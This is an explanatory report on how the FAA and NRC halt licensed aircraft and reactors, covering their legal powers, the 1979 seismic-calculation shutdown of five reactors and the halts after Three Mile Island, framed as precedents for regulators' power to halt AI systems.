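# Aircraft groundings and nuclear shutdown orders as precedents for halting AI

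## Who can stop a licensed aircraft or reactor, and on what grounds

Airliners and nuclear reactors need a government's permission to operate, and the agency that grants it can also withdraw it. In the United States, that agency is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for aircraft and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for civilian reactors. Both have stopped machines already in use. The FAA grounded the DC-10 airliner in 1979 and the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, and the NRC shut down five reactors at once in March 1979. German and Japanese reactors stopped in larger numbers after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Governments have since begun to halt AI systems too (the suspension of two AI models in June 2026 is one example). When has a regulator stopped a licensed technology already in use, and what would that teach anyone who wants the power to halt AI?

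A halt is any stop to an operation already under way, whether a regulator orders it, a government asks for it or the operator agrees to it. A grounding is a halt to flights by all or some aircraft of one type.

### What the licence permits

A type certificate is the FAA's approval of an aircraft design. To get one, a manufacturer submits the aircraft's drawings, specifications and manufacturing processes, along with test reports and calculations. Under the certification rules in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the manufacturer must show that the design meets every applicable requirement. For an airliner, the FAA must also find that "no feature or characteristic makes it unsafe". The approval covers every aircraft of that design. Each aircraft still needs its own airworthiness certificate, but the FAA can compare it with the approved design instead of evaluating the design again.

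Neither certificate normally expires. A type certificate lasts until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends it, revokes it or sets an end date, according to the rule reprinted in training material from ARSA (2026), the trade association for aircraft repair stations. Under eCFR's *§ 21.181 Duration*, a standard airworthiness certificate lasts as long as the aircraft stays on the US register and its owner maintains it properly, unless the FAA steps in.

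A reactor operating licence allows a company to run a particular reactor at a particular site, within written limits on power, equipment and procedure. To stop several reactors that share a flaw, the NRC therefore has to act on several licences, whereas the FAA can stop a whole fleet by acting on one design. Reactor licences also run for decades. The American Nuclear Society reports in *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency's proposed rules would open the way to 40-year renewals and ultimately to 100 years of operation.

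Refusing permission at the start disappoints the applicant, but nobody else depends on the aircraft or reactor yet. By the time a defect appears in service, the owner has spent the money, airlines have sold seats months ahead and a grid operator is counting on the plant's output, so a halt affects people who had no part in the design.

The burden of proof also tends to shift to the regulator after approval. An applicant must show that an aircraft design is safe to get a certificate, but once the aircraft is flying, the FAA must find something wrong with it. Nuclear rules are similar. Under eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders*, an NRC order that changes an operating licence and amounts to a "backfit" (a new requirement on an existing plant) must satisfy a separate backfit rule unless the licensee consents. That rule generally requires the NRC to show that the change would substantially improve safety and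 justify its cost, though the NRC does not consider cost where adequate protection of the public is at stake. These requirements may change, since *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists an update to how the NRC sets new requirements for existing facilities among the changes the agency proposed in September 2026.

### The FAA's powers

The FAA's usual tool is the airworthiness directive, a binding rule on an aircraft type. Under section 39.5 of the eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, in its text of June 2026, the FAA issues one when it finds that "an unsafe condition exists in the product" and that others built to the same design probably have or will develop the same problem. A crack caused by the design would meet the second condition, but a faulty repair on a single aeroplane would not. The FAA does not have to wait for a crash. The regulation sets no numerical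 threshold for "unsafe", so the FAA judges whether a condition qualifies.

A directive can require inspections, repairs or operating limits, including a ban on flight until the owner complies. Every flight out of compliance is a separate violation. Operators may propose a different fix if it gives an acceptable level of safety, and they can often get permission to fly an aircraft empty to a repair base. A grounding by directive therefore tends to specify the work required before flights can resume.

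Directives can take time to issue. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, an internal review board first decides whether an unsafe condition exists, and the agency then typically publishes a proposal before the final rule. In urgent cases, the FAA can issue a final rule immediately and ask for comments afterwards.

The FAA can also amend, suspend or revoke a certificate, including a type certificate. Section 44709 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the federal transport statute, allows the FAA's Administrator to do this after a reinspection or other investigation, if the Administrator decides that safety and the public interest require it. A suspension lasts for a time or until the holder meets conditions. Revocation ends the certificate, so a manufacturer that wanted to return the design to service would have to apply again.

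Here the FAA must give the holder its reasons and, except in an emergency, hear the holder's answer before it acts. The holder can then appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the separate agency that investigates accidents. The Board does not have to accept the FAA's findings of fact. An appeal puts the order on hold, so flights could in principle continue while the Board decides, which it must do within 60 days.

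If the Administrator tells the Board that an emergency requires the order to take effect immediately, it does so without waiting for an appeal. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the Board to review whether there is an emergency, and the Board has five days to answer. If the Board finds no emergency, the order is suspended during the appeal.

Congress added that five-day check in 2000, after complaints about the FAA's enforcement. In 1998 the GAO, the audit office of Congress, noted that some critics thought the FAA too slow and too soft on safety violations, while others thought it too quick to use emergency orders. The GAO found that in fiscal years 1990 to 1997, nearly 60 per cent of these orders were against pilots' operating or medical certificates, and more than three-quarters of the cases that began with an emergency order ended in suspension or revocation. That is some evidence against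 the charge of haste, but it comes mostly from cases against pilots, and suspending one person's licence is a much smaller decision than suspending a design that hundreds of aircraft share.

The FAA's broadest power is in section 46105(c) of the U.S. Code (*§ 46105. Regulations and orders*, April 2026 edition). When the Administrator "is of the opinion that an emergency exists" in air safety and that it needs immediate action, the Administrator may issue orders at once, "with or without notice". The FAA must then immediately begin a proceeding about the emergency. An opinion is a low bar, because the Administrator can form one before finishing an investigation or knowing the cause. Section 46105(c) also doesn't provide for a five-day review by the NTSB. Courts can review an order after the FAA issues it. *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019),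 the FAA order that grounded the 737 MAX, gave anyone with a substantial interest 60 days to petition a federal court of appeals.

An emergency grounding order, like an airworthiness directive, leaves the type certificate in place. The design stays approved, but nobody may fly the aircraft. The FAA can therefore lift its order without certifying the aircraft again.

### The NRC's orders

The NRC acts mainly under 10 CFR 2.202, the section of its rules that covers orders to modify, suspend or revoke a licence. An order must allege either violations or "potentially hazardous conditions or other facts deemed to be sufficient ground" for the action, so a plant can lose its permission to run without breaking any rule. The licensee ordinarily has 20 days to answer under oath and demand a hearing, and can contest the order before it takes effect.

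Older nuclear cases call such a document a show-cause order, because it required the licensee to explain why the NRC should not change, suspend or revoke the licence. The current text no longer uses the phrase. In a February 1990 memorandum, *Revisions to Procedures to Issue Orders*, the Commission's secretary recorded the commissioners' agreement to separate orders that can affect a licence from demands for information, and to offer no hearing on the demands (Chilk, 1990). The NRC rewrote the section the following year.

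The stronger instrument is the immediately effective order, which binds the licensee before any hearing. Section 2.202 of the NRC's rules has provided for it since 1962. The NRC may issue one when public health, safety or interest requires it, or when the violation was wilful, and must give its reasons. The licensee can ask a presiding officer, usually a panel of the NRC's own administrative judges, to set aside the immediate effect on the ground that the order rests not on adequate evidence "but on mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error".

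The NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) quotes a licensing board's definition of adequate evidence as "reliable, probative, and substantial (but not preponderant) evidence". Preponderant evidence, the usual standard in a civil lawsuit, shows that a claim is more likely true than false. The NRC's staff can therefore keep a reactor shut on evidence that would not yet win at a full trial, as long as they have more than a suspicion.

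The 2015 rule also clarified the burden of proof. A licensing board judge had worried that the old wording put the whole burden on the recipient of the order. The licensee now has to file a motion supported by affidavits or other evidence, but the staff has to persuade the presiding officer that adequate evidence supports the order and that it needed to take effect immediately. The staff has five days to respond to the motion, and the NRC expects a ruling generally within 15 days.

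The rules heavily favour the regulator while a licensee's challenge to an immediately effective NRC shutdown order is pending. The presiding officer may not pause the order during the challenge. If the officer rules that the order should not have taken immediate effect, that ruling goes to the Commission and has no force until the Commission acts. By contrast, an NTSB ruling that no emergency exists directly suspends the effect of an FAA emergency order.

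Licensing boards have applied the test with different results. In the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2005), the judges refused to lift an immediate suspension of two radioactive-materials licences that Safety Light Corporation held in Pennsylvania. In the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2020), a different panel sided with Joseph Shea, whom the NRC had barred from licensed nuclear work. The panel ruled on 3 November, six weeks after Shea filed his motion on 22 September, so the 15-day target is not always met. Shea's success suggests that the standard places some limit on the NRC staff. But neither dispute concerned an operating reactor, where the staff would have far more at stake and a much better-funded opponent.

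The NRC has been rapidly rewriting its rules since May 2025, when President Trump signed *Executive Order 14300* (2025). It calls for the NRC to decide within 18 months whether a new reactor may be built and run, and within one year whether an existing one may keep running. In November 2025 the NRC rescinded some of its rules of practice, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025). Section 2.202's amendment record shows no change in 2025 and one on 30 March 2026, but the text as of July 2026 still contains the adequate-evidence test and the ban on pausing an order.

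Later reforms have focused on issuing licences faster. A final rule of 30 October 2026 sets timetables for contested hearings on licence applications (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). A proposal of 1 July would also amend Part 2 of the rules, which contains section 2.202, so the text of that section could still change (Power Magazine, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). Enforcement has stayed roughly level so far, with 71 escalated actions in 2025 and 73 in 2024, by Morgan Lewis's count. Most of these actions are much less severe than a shutdown, though, so the count doesn't show whether the NRC would stop a reactor today.

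### Halts by agreement and by request

Many halts happen without a contested order. A licensee that expects to lose may prefer to consent to an order under section 2.202. It then gives up its right to a hearing and to any later court challenge on the points it has accepted, and the order has the same force as one made after a hearing. The NRC can also settle for less, such as a letter recording what the operator has promised to do before restart. Operators agree to these halts under threat of an order, and the threat is credible because the NRC can shut down a plant before holding a hearing.

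Airlines can also ground their own aircraft. Piechowicz's *Grounding*, a law student's account of the 737 MAX case, distinguishes an airline that stops flying an aircraft type from a state that bans the type from its airspace. The airline is regulating itself and can resume flights when it chooses. The state's ban binds every operator that wants to fly there, including those whose home regulator sees no problem.

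A political request to halt operations has a weaker legal basis than a formal order. A minister or head of government asks an operator to stop without issuing an order or a formal safety finding, as Japan's prime minister did with the Hamaoka nuclear plant in 2011. A request can work within days, but it gives the operator no order to appeal and no evidence to contest, and it may leave the conditions for restarting undefined. The operator can refuse in principle, but whether it can in practice depends on what else the government controls.

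We therefore learn little about what caused a halt from knowing who formally ordered it, and we need to track four other factors in every case. The first is speed, measured from the day the regulator had the relevant information, which may be long before a crash or a headline. The second is the evidence the regulator had when it acted, as distinct from what investigators learned later. The third is political pressure, which can push for or against a halt, sometimes both in the same week. The fourth is the industry's response, which ranges from stopping early voluntarily to fighting the order in court, and often determines how long the halt lasts.

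The cases also differ in what triggered them. Some followed a visible failure, which is a crash, accident or other harm that investigators can examine. Others followed a latent hazard, which is a defect or weakness found through analysis, inspection or testing before it caused harm. The law allows a halt on either ground, because an "unsafe condition" in an aircraft or a "potentially hazardous" one at a reactor need not have hurt anybody.

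## March 1979: five reactors shut down over a calculation error

On 13 March 1979 the NRC ordered five reactors in the eastern United States to shut down within 48 hours, although no pipe had burst and no earthquake had struck. It acted because of an error in a computer program that Stone and Webster, the engineering firm behind all five plants, had used to calculate how much stress an earthquake would put on the plants' pipes.

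### From an overweight valve to a shutdown

The error surfaced at Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania, where the operator, Duquesne Light, was modifying the safety injection system, which pumps water into the reactor if it loses coolant. The utility had learned that some of the system's valves were heavier than the maker's drawings showed, so Stone and Webster recalculated the pipe stresses with a newer program, NUPIPE. Some came out much higher than with the old program, PIPESTRESS, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 79-06, Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979).

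More than five months passed before that discrepancy led to an order. A chronology that the NRC (1979) sent to Congress begins on 2 October 1978, when Stone and Webster told the station manager about what it thought was a mistake in some old hand calculations. Duquesne pressed for details and notified the NRC's regional office late that month. On 9 November it told the NRC that its first report had been wrong and the stresses were acceptable. An NRC inspector had already asked how anyone could be sure that the error affected only six points in one system at one plant, and he kept asking questions. In its full report of 6 December, Duquesne declared the corrective action complete and mentioned, without elaborating, that the two programs added up forces differently.

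The NRC lost time too. Its staff agreed on 22 December that there might be a problem, but the regional office did not send headquarters a memorandum about it until 18 January, and in early February the two offices found that nobody had formally transferred the case. The NRC asked for a computer run on 1 March, but Stone and Webster had a policy against handing over proprietary data, so the NRC had to wait another week for a meeting. Its reviewers went into that meeting, on 8 March, believing that both programs were sound and that somebody had entered bad inputs. They learned there, 19 weeks after the NRC received the first report, that the old program's method was wrong. The NRC acted five days later.

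The NRC had also missed earlier chances to catch the error. In its *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart*, the agency admitted that in December 1974 it had published guidance on combining earthquake loads but had not checked older plants against it. The Reactor Safety Study, a large federal risk assessment of 1975, had examined the Surry plant in Virginia and judged its method of combining loads "not correct". But the study's team wrongly assumed that the designers had ignored plus and minus signs, which would have made the results err on the safe side.

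### How opposite loads cancelled

An earthquake shakes a plant sideways and vertically at once, and each kind of shaking moves a bent pipe in both directions. Sideways shaking might push a pipe support up while vertical shaking pushes it down. PIPESTRESS calculated the peak load from each kind of shaking separately, then added the peaks with their signs, so opposite loads cancelled.

That would be right only if the two peaks always occurred at the same instant. The program had no information about timing. A time-history analysis, which follows the loads from moment to moment, can properly subtract one load from another, but it is far more complex. Without that analysis, engineers should either ignore the signs and add the loads, or take the square root of the sum of their squares, which allows for the peaks probably not coinciding.

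Suppose that sideways shaking produces a stress of +10 units at some point on a pipe, and vertical shaking produces −9:

- Adding with signs: 10 − 9 = 1
- Square root of the sum of squares: √(10² + 9²) = √181 ≈ 13.5
- Adding without signs: 10 + 9 = 19

The program would report a stress of 1 where the accepted method gives 13.5, and a designer who trusted it could install a support far too weak for the load. If both stresses were positive, adding them with their signs would give 19, more than the accepted method gives. So the fault left some pipes weaker than intended but not others, and nobody could tell which without redoing the calculations.

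Some of the affected pipes carried coolant to the reactor, and others would supply emergency cooling if those broke. A plant can normally survive a broken coolant pipe because the emergency system takes over. Harold Denton, the NRC's director of reactor regulation, explained in a letter to a Maine businessman that one earthquake could both cause an accident at these plants and disable the equipment meant to deal with it.

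### The orders and the outages

The orders were show-cause orders with immediate effect. The NRC's *Order to Show Cause* for Beaver Valley gave the owners 48 hours to reach cold shutdown and the usual 20 days to answer. To restart, they had to reanalyse every affected safety system with a sound computer program and repair whatever failed the engineering code. Duquesne had stopped generating power there on 9 March and decided on its own to go to cold shutdown before the NRC made its final decision. By then, Stone and Webster's first reruns of the calculations had shown stresses above the allowable limits in the pipes as well as in their supports.

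The NRC's answers to Hart give the dates on which the orders ended and the net daily cost of replacement power:

| Reactor | Order ended (1979) | Time under the order | Replacement power, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine Yankee, Maine | 24 May | 72 days | $450,000 |
| Beaver Valley 1, Pennsylvania | August | about 5 months | $160,000 |
| FitzPatrick, New York | 14 August | 154 days | $330,000 |
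| Surry 1, Virginia | 22 August | 162 days | $340,000 |
| Surry 2, Virginia | Already shut for steam generator work | Still shut in October | No estimate |

The outages lasted much longer than the NRC had expected. *Five large nuclear power plants being shut down* (1979), an Associated Press report in the Fort Myers News-Press, put their likely length at a month or more. By April, the NRC estimated that all four operating units could restart by early June at best. In *Answers to Commissioner Ahearne's Questions*, a memorandum to the commissioners, Kenneke (1979) offered one explanation for the slow progress. When a pipe failed the new calculation, the utilities tried a more sophisticated calculation before committing to new hardware. They apparently feared that a hardware change would count as a plant modification and require a hearing before restart. If so, the hearing requirement, which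 was meant to protect safety, gave them a reason to delay strengthening the pipes.

The reanalysis found fewer weak pipes than the NRC had feared. In June, Surry's owner, Virginia Electric and Power Company, asked to restart immediately, reporting that none of the piping reanalysed so far needed repair or replacement. Beaver Valley had to modify six pipe supports, add three snubbers (shock absorbers for pipes) and reinforce at least one connection. About 95 per cent of its calculated stresses and loads would have stayed within the limits in the earthquake the plant was meant to withstand. The NRC thought the rest might stay within the limits only in shaking less than half as strong. It expected shaking of that lesser strength at the site once in hundreds of years or more.

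Much of the trouble also had nothing to do with the program. At the NRC's *Briefing on Seismic Design Capability of Operating Reactors* (1979), on 28 June, staff reported that 11 of the 42 Surry pipe problems they had reviewed needed new hardware. Of the nine they had examined closely, seven came from differences between the drawings and the plant as built, and only one came from the faulty addition. By then, staff had found significant differences of this kind at 11 operating reactors, including missing supports and one pipe with a six-foot offset where the drawings showed a straight run. The NRC was about to tell plants to check their safety-related piping against the drawings.

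### Bulletin 79-07 and the other plants

On 14 April, the NRC sent *Bulletin 79-07* (1979) to the owners of every reactor with an operating licence or construction permit. It asked them whether their designers had made the same error, letting positive and negative earthquake loads cancel out when adding them, and which safety systems this affected. Owners also had to show that their piping analysis programs had been tested against standard problems or other programs. Those who found the error had to submit a plan for reanalysis and estimate how well the plant could withstand an earthquake in the meantime. Owners of operating plants had 10 days to reply, and owners of plants under construction had 45.

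The replies showed that the method had been used for 25 operating reactors, the original five and 20 others. It had been used extensively for about half of the 25. The error had appeared in at least five programs, several of them apparently developed independently. Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner, called the method "dead wrong" at the June briefing and wondered how so many expert firms had adopted it. The staff answered that this kind of earthquake analysis had been new, and that before 1972 the regulator had taken no position on how to add the loads.

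None of the other 20 received a shutdown order. Brunswick 1 and 2 in North Carolina shut down voluntarily for a time. Pilgrim in Massachusetts had to shut down under its own operating limits when the review found faulty snubber installations, and Salem 1 in New Jersey was down under what the NRC called an immediate action letter. Most of the rest had used the method on only a few pipes. Gilinsky asked whether the NRC was holding every plant to the same standard, since Brunswick had used the method extensively and was running again before it had finished its reanalysis. Staff replied that Brunswick's owner had shown enough spare margin elsewhere in the design, and that the plants still under orders had not yet done so. Years later, *Closeout of IE Bulletin 79-07*, a review by the contractor Parameter, Inc., found that the NRC could close the matter at 111 of 124 facilities and proposed follow-up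 at the other 13.

### Was it worth the oil?

The shutdowns came during the oil shortage that followed the Iranian revolution, and many objections were about cost. A Virginia couple wrote to President Carter that an earthquake strong enough to damage the reactors would kill far more people in collapsing buildings. They asked whether the government would also close the highways until they were safe, and proposed spreading the repairs over a reasonable period. Denton replied in a letter from the NRC (1979) that even if an earthquake damaged populated areas, it must not also cause radioactive contamination. The NRC also received letters praising the decision.

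FitzPatrick's owner asked the NRC to rescind its order immediately, arguing that the site was seismically inactive and that similar Japanese reactors had withstood earthquakes well. In Congress, witnesses for Stone and Webster said that the NRC could have lowered the reactors' power, kept an earthquake watch or added staff instead of shutting the reactors down. NRC chairman Joseph Hendrie rejected all three alternatives in a letter to Representative John Dingell. He wrote that lower power would not reduce the pressure or temperature in the pipes, that nobody could forecast earthquakes accurately, and that extra staff would be unlikely to change what operators did during one. Dingell had also asked how promptly Stone and Webster had reported the error, and Hendrie replied that the delay troubled the NRC too and that it had opened a special inspection into a possible breach of the reporting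 rules.

The nuclear-power advocate Jack Devanney has since argued against the halt on economic grounds. By his figures, it raised American oil demand by 180,000 barrels a day and cost consumers about $350 million over three months, to avoid a small chance that some pipe supports would fail. He would have kept the plants running and strengthened the supports at the next planned outage.

Devanney's oil figure is too high by at least a factor of two. The NRC's estimates for Hart add up to 75,000 barrels a day, because Beaver Valley's replacement power came mainly from coal and Surry 2 was already shut. The Energy Department's estimates in Kenneke's memorandum come to only about 92,000, even though they assume that burning coal to replace Beaver Valley's power would force some other region to burn oil. The Associated Press gave 60,126. Devanney seems to have assumed that all five units would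 have run at full power and that oil replaced all their output. His cost estimate is also too high, even though the outages lasted longer than he supposed. Multiplying the NRC's daily costs by the actual time under the orders gives about $160 million. If oil had cost $30 a barrel throughout, the price he gives for the end of 1979, the total would have been about $300 million.

That is still a lot of money, and Devanney is right that the NRC did not weigh it against the risk. Kenneke confirmed that neither the utilities nor the NRC's staff had tried to compare the two, partly because the consequences of a severe earthquake were so hard to predict. The NRC's lawyers also believed it had no authority to consider the demand for imported oil when deciding what adequate safety required. But it could let plants run while repairs were pending if it first found that this posed no undue risk. Devanney's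 alternative was therefore legal, but in March the NRC lacked the evidence to make that finding.

Denton told Congress that each site had between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an earthquake stronger than its plant was designed for. Across the four sites, that is at most about a 1 in 250 chance during a year's delay, though the NRC warned that such estimates could be wrong by more than a factor of ten. Such an earthquake might not have broken anything, because nuclear plants are designed with large margins. But the NRC estimated that the newly found deficiencies made a core melt three to four times as likely as the Reactor Safety Study had calculated. Two weeks after the shutdown orders, the accident at Three Mile Island happened. Asked why it had acted faster here than with Three Mile Island's sister reactors, the NRC again cited the danger that a single event could defeat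 several safety systems. On 17 April, five weeks into the halt, a magnitude 4.0 earthquake struck about 10 kilometres from Maine Yankee. People in the control room felt it, but it did no damage.

The criticism is stronger against the length of the halt than against the decision to impose it. On 13 March the NRC knew that some pipes exceeded their limits but did not know how many others did. By late June it knew that the program had caused few of the problems at Surry, yet Surry 1 stayed shut for almost two more months. When the NRC let the reactor restart, it gave the owner another 60 days to finish analysing the pipe supports outside the containment building.

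## 1979–1985: reactor shutdowns and the licensing pause after Three Mile Island

Fifteen days after the NRC shut down five reactors over an earthquake calculation, an accident wrecked a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The NRC responded with three halts. The owners of similar reactors agreed to shut them down until they had made specific changes, new plants got no operating licences for most of a year, and the undamaged reactor next to the wrecked one stayed shut until October 1985.

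### The accident and the warning from Davis-Besse

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island Unit 2 stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it but then stuck open. The control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A gauge wrongly suggested that the system was too full, so the operators cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water, and about half the core melted. NEI's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, a fact sheet from the industry's trade body, attributes the accident to failed equipment and operators who could not tell what state the reactor was in. It adds that the accident injured nobody and released too little radiation to have a discernible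 effect on health.

Much the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse in Ohio, the plant whose corroded reactor lid led to another shutdown dispute in 2001. In September 1977 Davis-Besse lost its feedwater, the same kind of valve stuck open, and the operators cut back the emergency pumps. But the reactor was at low power, and somebody closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock and Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, warned colleagues in early 1978 that the same mistake at higher power could uncover the core. The company had not sent its customers new instructions by the time of the accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC also knew about the Davis-Besse event and enclosed an account of it with its first bulletin on the accident, *Nuclear Incident at Three Mile Island* (1979), on 1 April.

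### The other Babcock and Wilcox reactors

Babcock and Wilcox had supplied nine of the roughly 70 reactors then licensed to operate in the United States, including both at Three Mile Island. Its steam generators held relatively little water, so they could boil dry within minutes of losing their water supply. The relief valve was also set to open at a lower pressure than the pressure that triggered a reactor shutdown, so a fairly ordinary fault could open it. In April the NRC had the owners reverse the two settings.

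Some critics wanted to go further and close every nuclear plant in the country, according to Time's *Nixing Nukes*. The article also describes the opposing worry that losing so much capacity just before summer could leave the grid short. On 25 April the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group, asked the commissioners to shut every Babcock and Wilcox plant until somebody understood the accident. But in May, Denton received a telegram, forwarded by a congressman, from the president of Mississippi Power and Light, who was concerned about closing the nine plants.

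The NRC's staff negotiated the shutdowns with the plants' owners. On 7 May the commissioners voted 5–0 for orders covering Rancho Seco in California and the three Oconee units in South Carolina. According to the NRC's record of the vote, the orders confirmed what the staff and the owners had already agreed. Similar orders followed in mid-May for Arkansas Nuclear One, Crystal River in Florida and Davis-Besse. Some of these plants were already shut down for other reasons, so their owners were agreeing to keep them shut.

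The short-term conditions followed closely from what had gone wrong. Owners had to make the backup feedwater supply faster and more reliable, and write procedures for controlling it if the plant's main control system failed. They had to make the reactor shut down automatically when it lost its main feedwater or its turbine tripped. They also had to analyse small coolant leaks, write instructions for handling them and train operators on a simulator that reproduced the accident. Owners could leave other improvements until after restart.

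Oconee had a more lenient shutdown schedule than the other plants. Its owner, Duke Power, shut Unit 3 on 28 April. According to the NRC's *Notice of Authorization to Resume Operation*, Duke had to shut a second unit by 12 May and the last by 19 May, unless it first made certain changes, such as making the emergency feedwater system start automatically. The UCS petitioned for an immediate shutdown of Units 1 and 2. It believed that the NRC had let them keep running because it feared a power shortage, and it attached an analysis showing that the region had ample reserves.

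The NRC refused on 18 May, replying that it had judged immediate shutdown unnecessary for safety "without regard for questions of power availability". The same letter notes that Peter Bradford, one of the five commissioners, disagreed. He had voted for the staggered schedule and thought power supply had been relevant, at least to his own judgment about timing, though he also thought the petition had become moot for practical purposes.

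The NRC let Oconee resume in May, and the other plants had permission by July. Opponents of Rancho Seco obtained a hearing that ran into 1981, but the reactor could operate during it. These halts were short mainly because each owner knew what it had to install, write or teach, and the NRC's staff could check the work without waiting for a judge.

### The pause in new licences

The licensing pause began without a rule or order. Denton mentioned in his reply to the congressman that the NRC had shifted resources to deal with the accident. Many of the people who would have reviewed new plants were now working on existing ones, and the NRC stopped issuing licences. The pause became more formal in November 1979, when the commissioners suspended the rule that let a licence take effect soon after a licensing board approved it. From then on, they would decide on each new licence themselves.

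President Carter appointed a commission to investigate the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the main problem was people and organisations, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose attitudes it thought had to change. Several members wanted a moratorium on new construction, but no version of one won a majority. The commission instead advised the NRC to decide case by case. Before licensing a plant, the NRC should consider which new safety improvements the plant needed, whether the company was competent to run it and train its operators, and whether state and local emergency plans were adequate.

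The NRC's own inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, reported in January 1980 and also blamed management more than hardware. Both inquiries recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator, but Congress did not do so. Carter had accepted the pause but urged the NRC to finish its reforms and resume licensing within six months.

The NRC resumed licensing in stages. On 29 February 1980 it licensed Sequoyah 1 in Tennessee for fuel loading and low-power testing only, according to its letter to the owner, *Sequoyah Nuclear Plant, Unit 1* (1980). Testing was limited to 5 per cent of the reactor's rated power, so the core would hold far less heat and radioactive material if something went wrong. The tests also let crews practise cooling the reactor without its main pumps. The NRC granted the first full-power licence to North Anna 2 in Virginia in August, 17 months after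 the accident, and granted Sequoyah 1's in September.

Sequoyah might have had to wait even without the accident. Its owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, is a federal agency and had disputed the NRC's power to fine it. According to UCS's *Fission Stories #89*, the NRC replied that it could not license Sequoyah until they settled the dispute. The Authority paid its $29,000 fine in January 1980, a month before it got the licence.

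### How the conditions for Unit 1 grew

Unit 1 at Three Mile Island was already down for refuelling when Unit 2 partially melted down. Both units had the same designer and the same operator, Metropolitan Edison, a subsidiary of General Public Utilities (GPU). On 2 July 1979 the NRC issued an immediately effective order to keep Unit 1 shut down. The commissioners said that they lacked "requisite reasonable assurance" of safe operation and that the public interest required a hearing before restart. Rancho Seco, by contrast, could run during its hearing.

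The restart hearing involved 13 parties and took more than 155 days, according to the Commission's order of 29 May 1985, which finally allowed the restart. In August 1979 the commissioners had asked a licensing board to examine the company's managerial ability as well as the plant's equipment. They expanded the scope in March 1980 by adding 13 specific management issues, which covered whether the company had enough staff and money, whether the accident had exposed incompetence, and whether the company could run one reactor while cleaning up the other.

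In August 1981 the board ruled for the company on management, with ten conditions. Shortly before that decision, the NRC's staff had told the board that two senior operators were under investigation for cheating in examinations the agency had set that April, and by December the board had reopened the management case. That month it approved the hardware, the separation of the two units and the emergency plans, provided the company corrected various deficiencies. After hearing evidence in the reopened case, the board again favoured restart in its *Partial Initial Decision* (1982), with four further conditions on training.

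The harder issue was whether the company was honest. Harold Hartman, a former Unit 2 operator, alleged that its staff had manipulated and falsified tests for leaks from the reactor's cooling system before the accident because the results exceeded the legal limit. Federal prosecutors charged Metropolitan Edison, which was convicted in February 1984 after pleading guilty to one count and no contest to six. The Justice Department had asked the NRC not to pursue the matter during the criminal case, which further delayed the agency. GPU's lawsuit to make Babcock and Wilcox pay for the accident raised more questions. The NRC's staff searched the trial record for evidence about GPU's own conduct and referred several matters to investigators.

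GPU responded by changing the people in charge. GPU Nuclear, a new subsidiary, had taken over the licence in 1982. In June 1983 it promised to keep Unit 2's former operators away from Unit 1, with one exception, and to put quality inspectors on every shift. Later it replaced its president and elected three outside directors, who formed a safety committee with its own staff. In July 1984 the NRC's staff reported that they would probably have opposed the restart had they known during the hearing how the old company had behaved, but they found the new company acceptable on its record since then.

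The company's honesty was plainly relevant to safety, because NRC inspectors cannot watch every leak test and a test protects nobody if operators invent the result. But whether the company was honest was almost impossible to settle, because no test can prove that managers are truthful in the way that one can show a pump starts automatically. Each new investigation into the past also gave opponents a reason to ask for more hearings. An internal NRC appeal board ordered further hearings on four issues. In February 1985 the commissioners cancelled the hearings on two of them, the leak tests at Unit 2 and those at Unit 1 before the accident. They reasoned that changes in staff and procedures had made the Unit 2 falsifications irrelevant to running Unit 1, and that investigators had found no pattern of falsification at Unit 1 itself.

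The commissioners left the other two issues for the licensing board to finish. One was operator training, which the board approved in early May. The other was a message from GPU's president, Herman Dieckamp, to Congressman Morris Udall in May 1979, denying that anyone at the plant had withheld evidence of damage to the core. The commissioners voted 4–1 to let Unit 1 restart before the board had ruled on Dieckamp's message. They wrote that the law obliged them to lift an immediately effective order once the concerns behind it had been adequately resolved, even if other proceedings continued. A federal appeals court kept the reactor shut while it considered challenges to that decision. Unit 1 restarted on 3 October 1985, after the Supreme Court declined to intervene.

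The six-year outage was due partly to the management dispute and partly to corrosion that had damaged the tubes in Unit 1's steam generators. A licensing board did not authorise operation with the repaired tubes until 1984. *Island Update* (1985), the newsletter of TMI Alert, a local group that opposed the restart, reported that GPU had made virtually all the hardware changes from 1979 and expected the plant to be physically ready in March 1985 if the latest tube repairs passed. On that timetable, the legal process held up a working reactor for about seven months. It may have caused a longer delay, since GPU had less reason to hurry the repairs without a restart date.

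The Christian Science Monitor reported that the industry welcomed the vote as a moral victory but that observers did not expect it to set a precedent for other troubled plants, because the circumstances were so unusual.

### Fear as a ground for keeping a reactor shut

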